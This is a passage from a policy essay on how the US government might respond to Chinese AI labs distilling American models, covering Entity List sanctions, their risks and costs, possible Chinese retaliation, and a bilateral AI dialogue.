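CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information about distillation and already have enough evidence to act, mainly because of its scale. An outside estimate puts the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic detected at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's R1 needed only about 6.4 billion for one important stage of its training. CNAS says that the total exceeds that amount even when divided among the three companies. This is true for MiniMax, which had most of the exchanges, but DeepSeek had only about 1 per cent of them. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they would come to 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1 needed for that stage.

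CNAS acknowledges the larger uncertainty about how much distillation added to Chinese models. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a good reason not to demand an exact figure before acting, and to choose measures that do little harm if the benefit to Chinese companies turns out to be small.

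The law requires little proof for a listing. Just Security quotes the Entity List standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A government could probably meet that standard with one good source, long before it would be wise to accuse anyone in public. Mahmood's testimony shows the risk of moving too soon. He told the committee that Ding had stolen Google's secrets to benefit China's national AI programme, as a jury had found. Four months later the judge threw out the counts that depended on that finding. The Justice Department is appealing, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), so Mahmood may yet prove right.

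Just Security proposes a gradual approach. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, it would bar American cloud companies from providing them with computing for training and sanction the people involved. Only then would it cut the laboratories off from the American financial system. At each step, the government would say what the companies had to do to have the measures lifted. This is better than imposing everything at once, because a company that has already suffered the worst penalty has little reason to change. It also leaves room to reverse a mistake. For a stolen model, however, the sequence could easily take longer than the model stays useful, and a laboratory can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

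Broad measures can also harm people uninvolved in the theft. The October order against DeepSeek covers tools that others build on DeepSeek's openly published code and applies to companies that sell to the government. The law firm Steptoe expects the order to discourage some of these companies from using DeepSeek's free models for any purpose (*Sanctions Update*, 2026). Just Security proposes exempting discussions of AI safety from a listing, so that researchers in both countries could keep talking about shared dangers.

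So far, China has threatened more retaliation than it is known to have carried out. Its Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" after the October sanctions without naming any. After the November chip rule, it said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). No specific measure had come to light by late November. But China could retaliate strongly by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. A truce covering those exports expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. Just Security warns that the United States has almost no capacity to process the heavier rare earths itself.

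The two governments are also talking. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump's preferred term for AI is "super intelligence") and to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said its aims included preventing misunderstandings and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the chip rule. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

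None of these reports mentions stolen models. An American official who used the channel to accuse China of holding one would probably get a denial, and the Chinese side would start looking for the source. The channel would be more useful if criminals had stolen the model, or if someone had in turn stolen it from the Chinese government. Both governments would then want to find the same copies, and each could see networks that the other couldn't.
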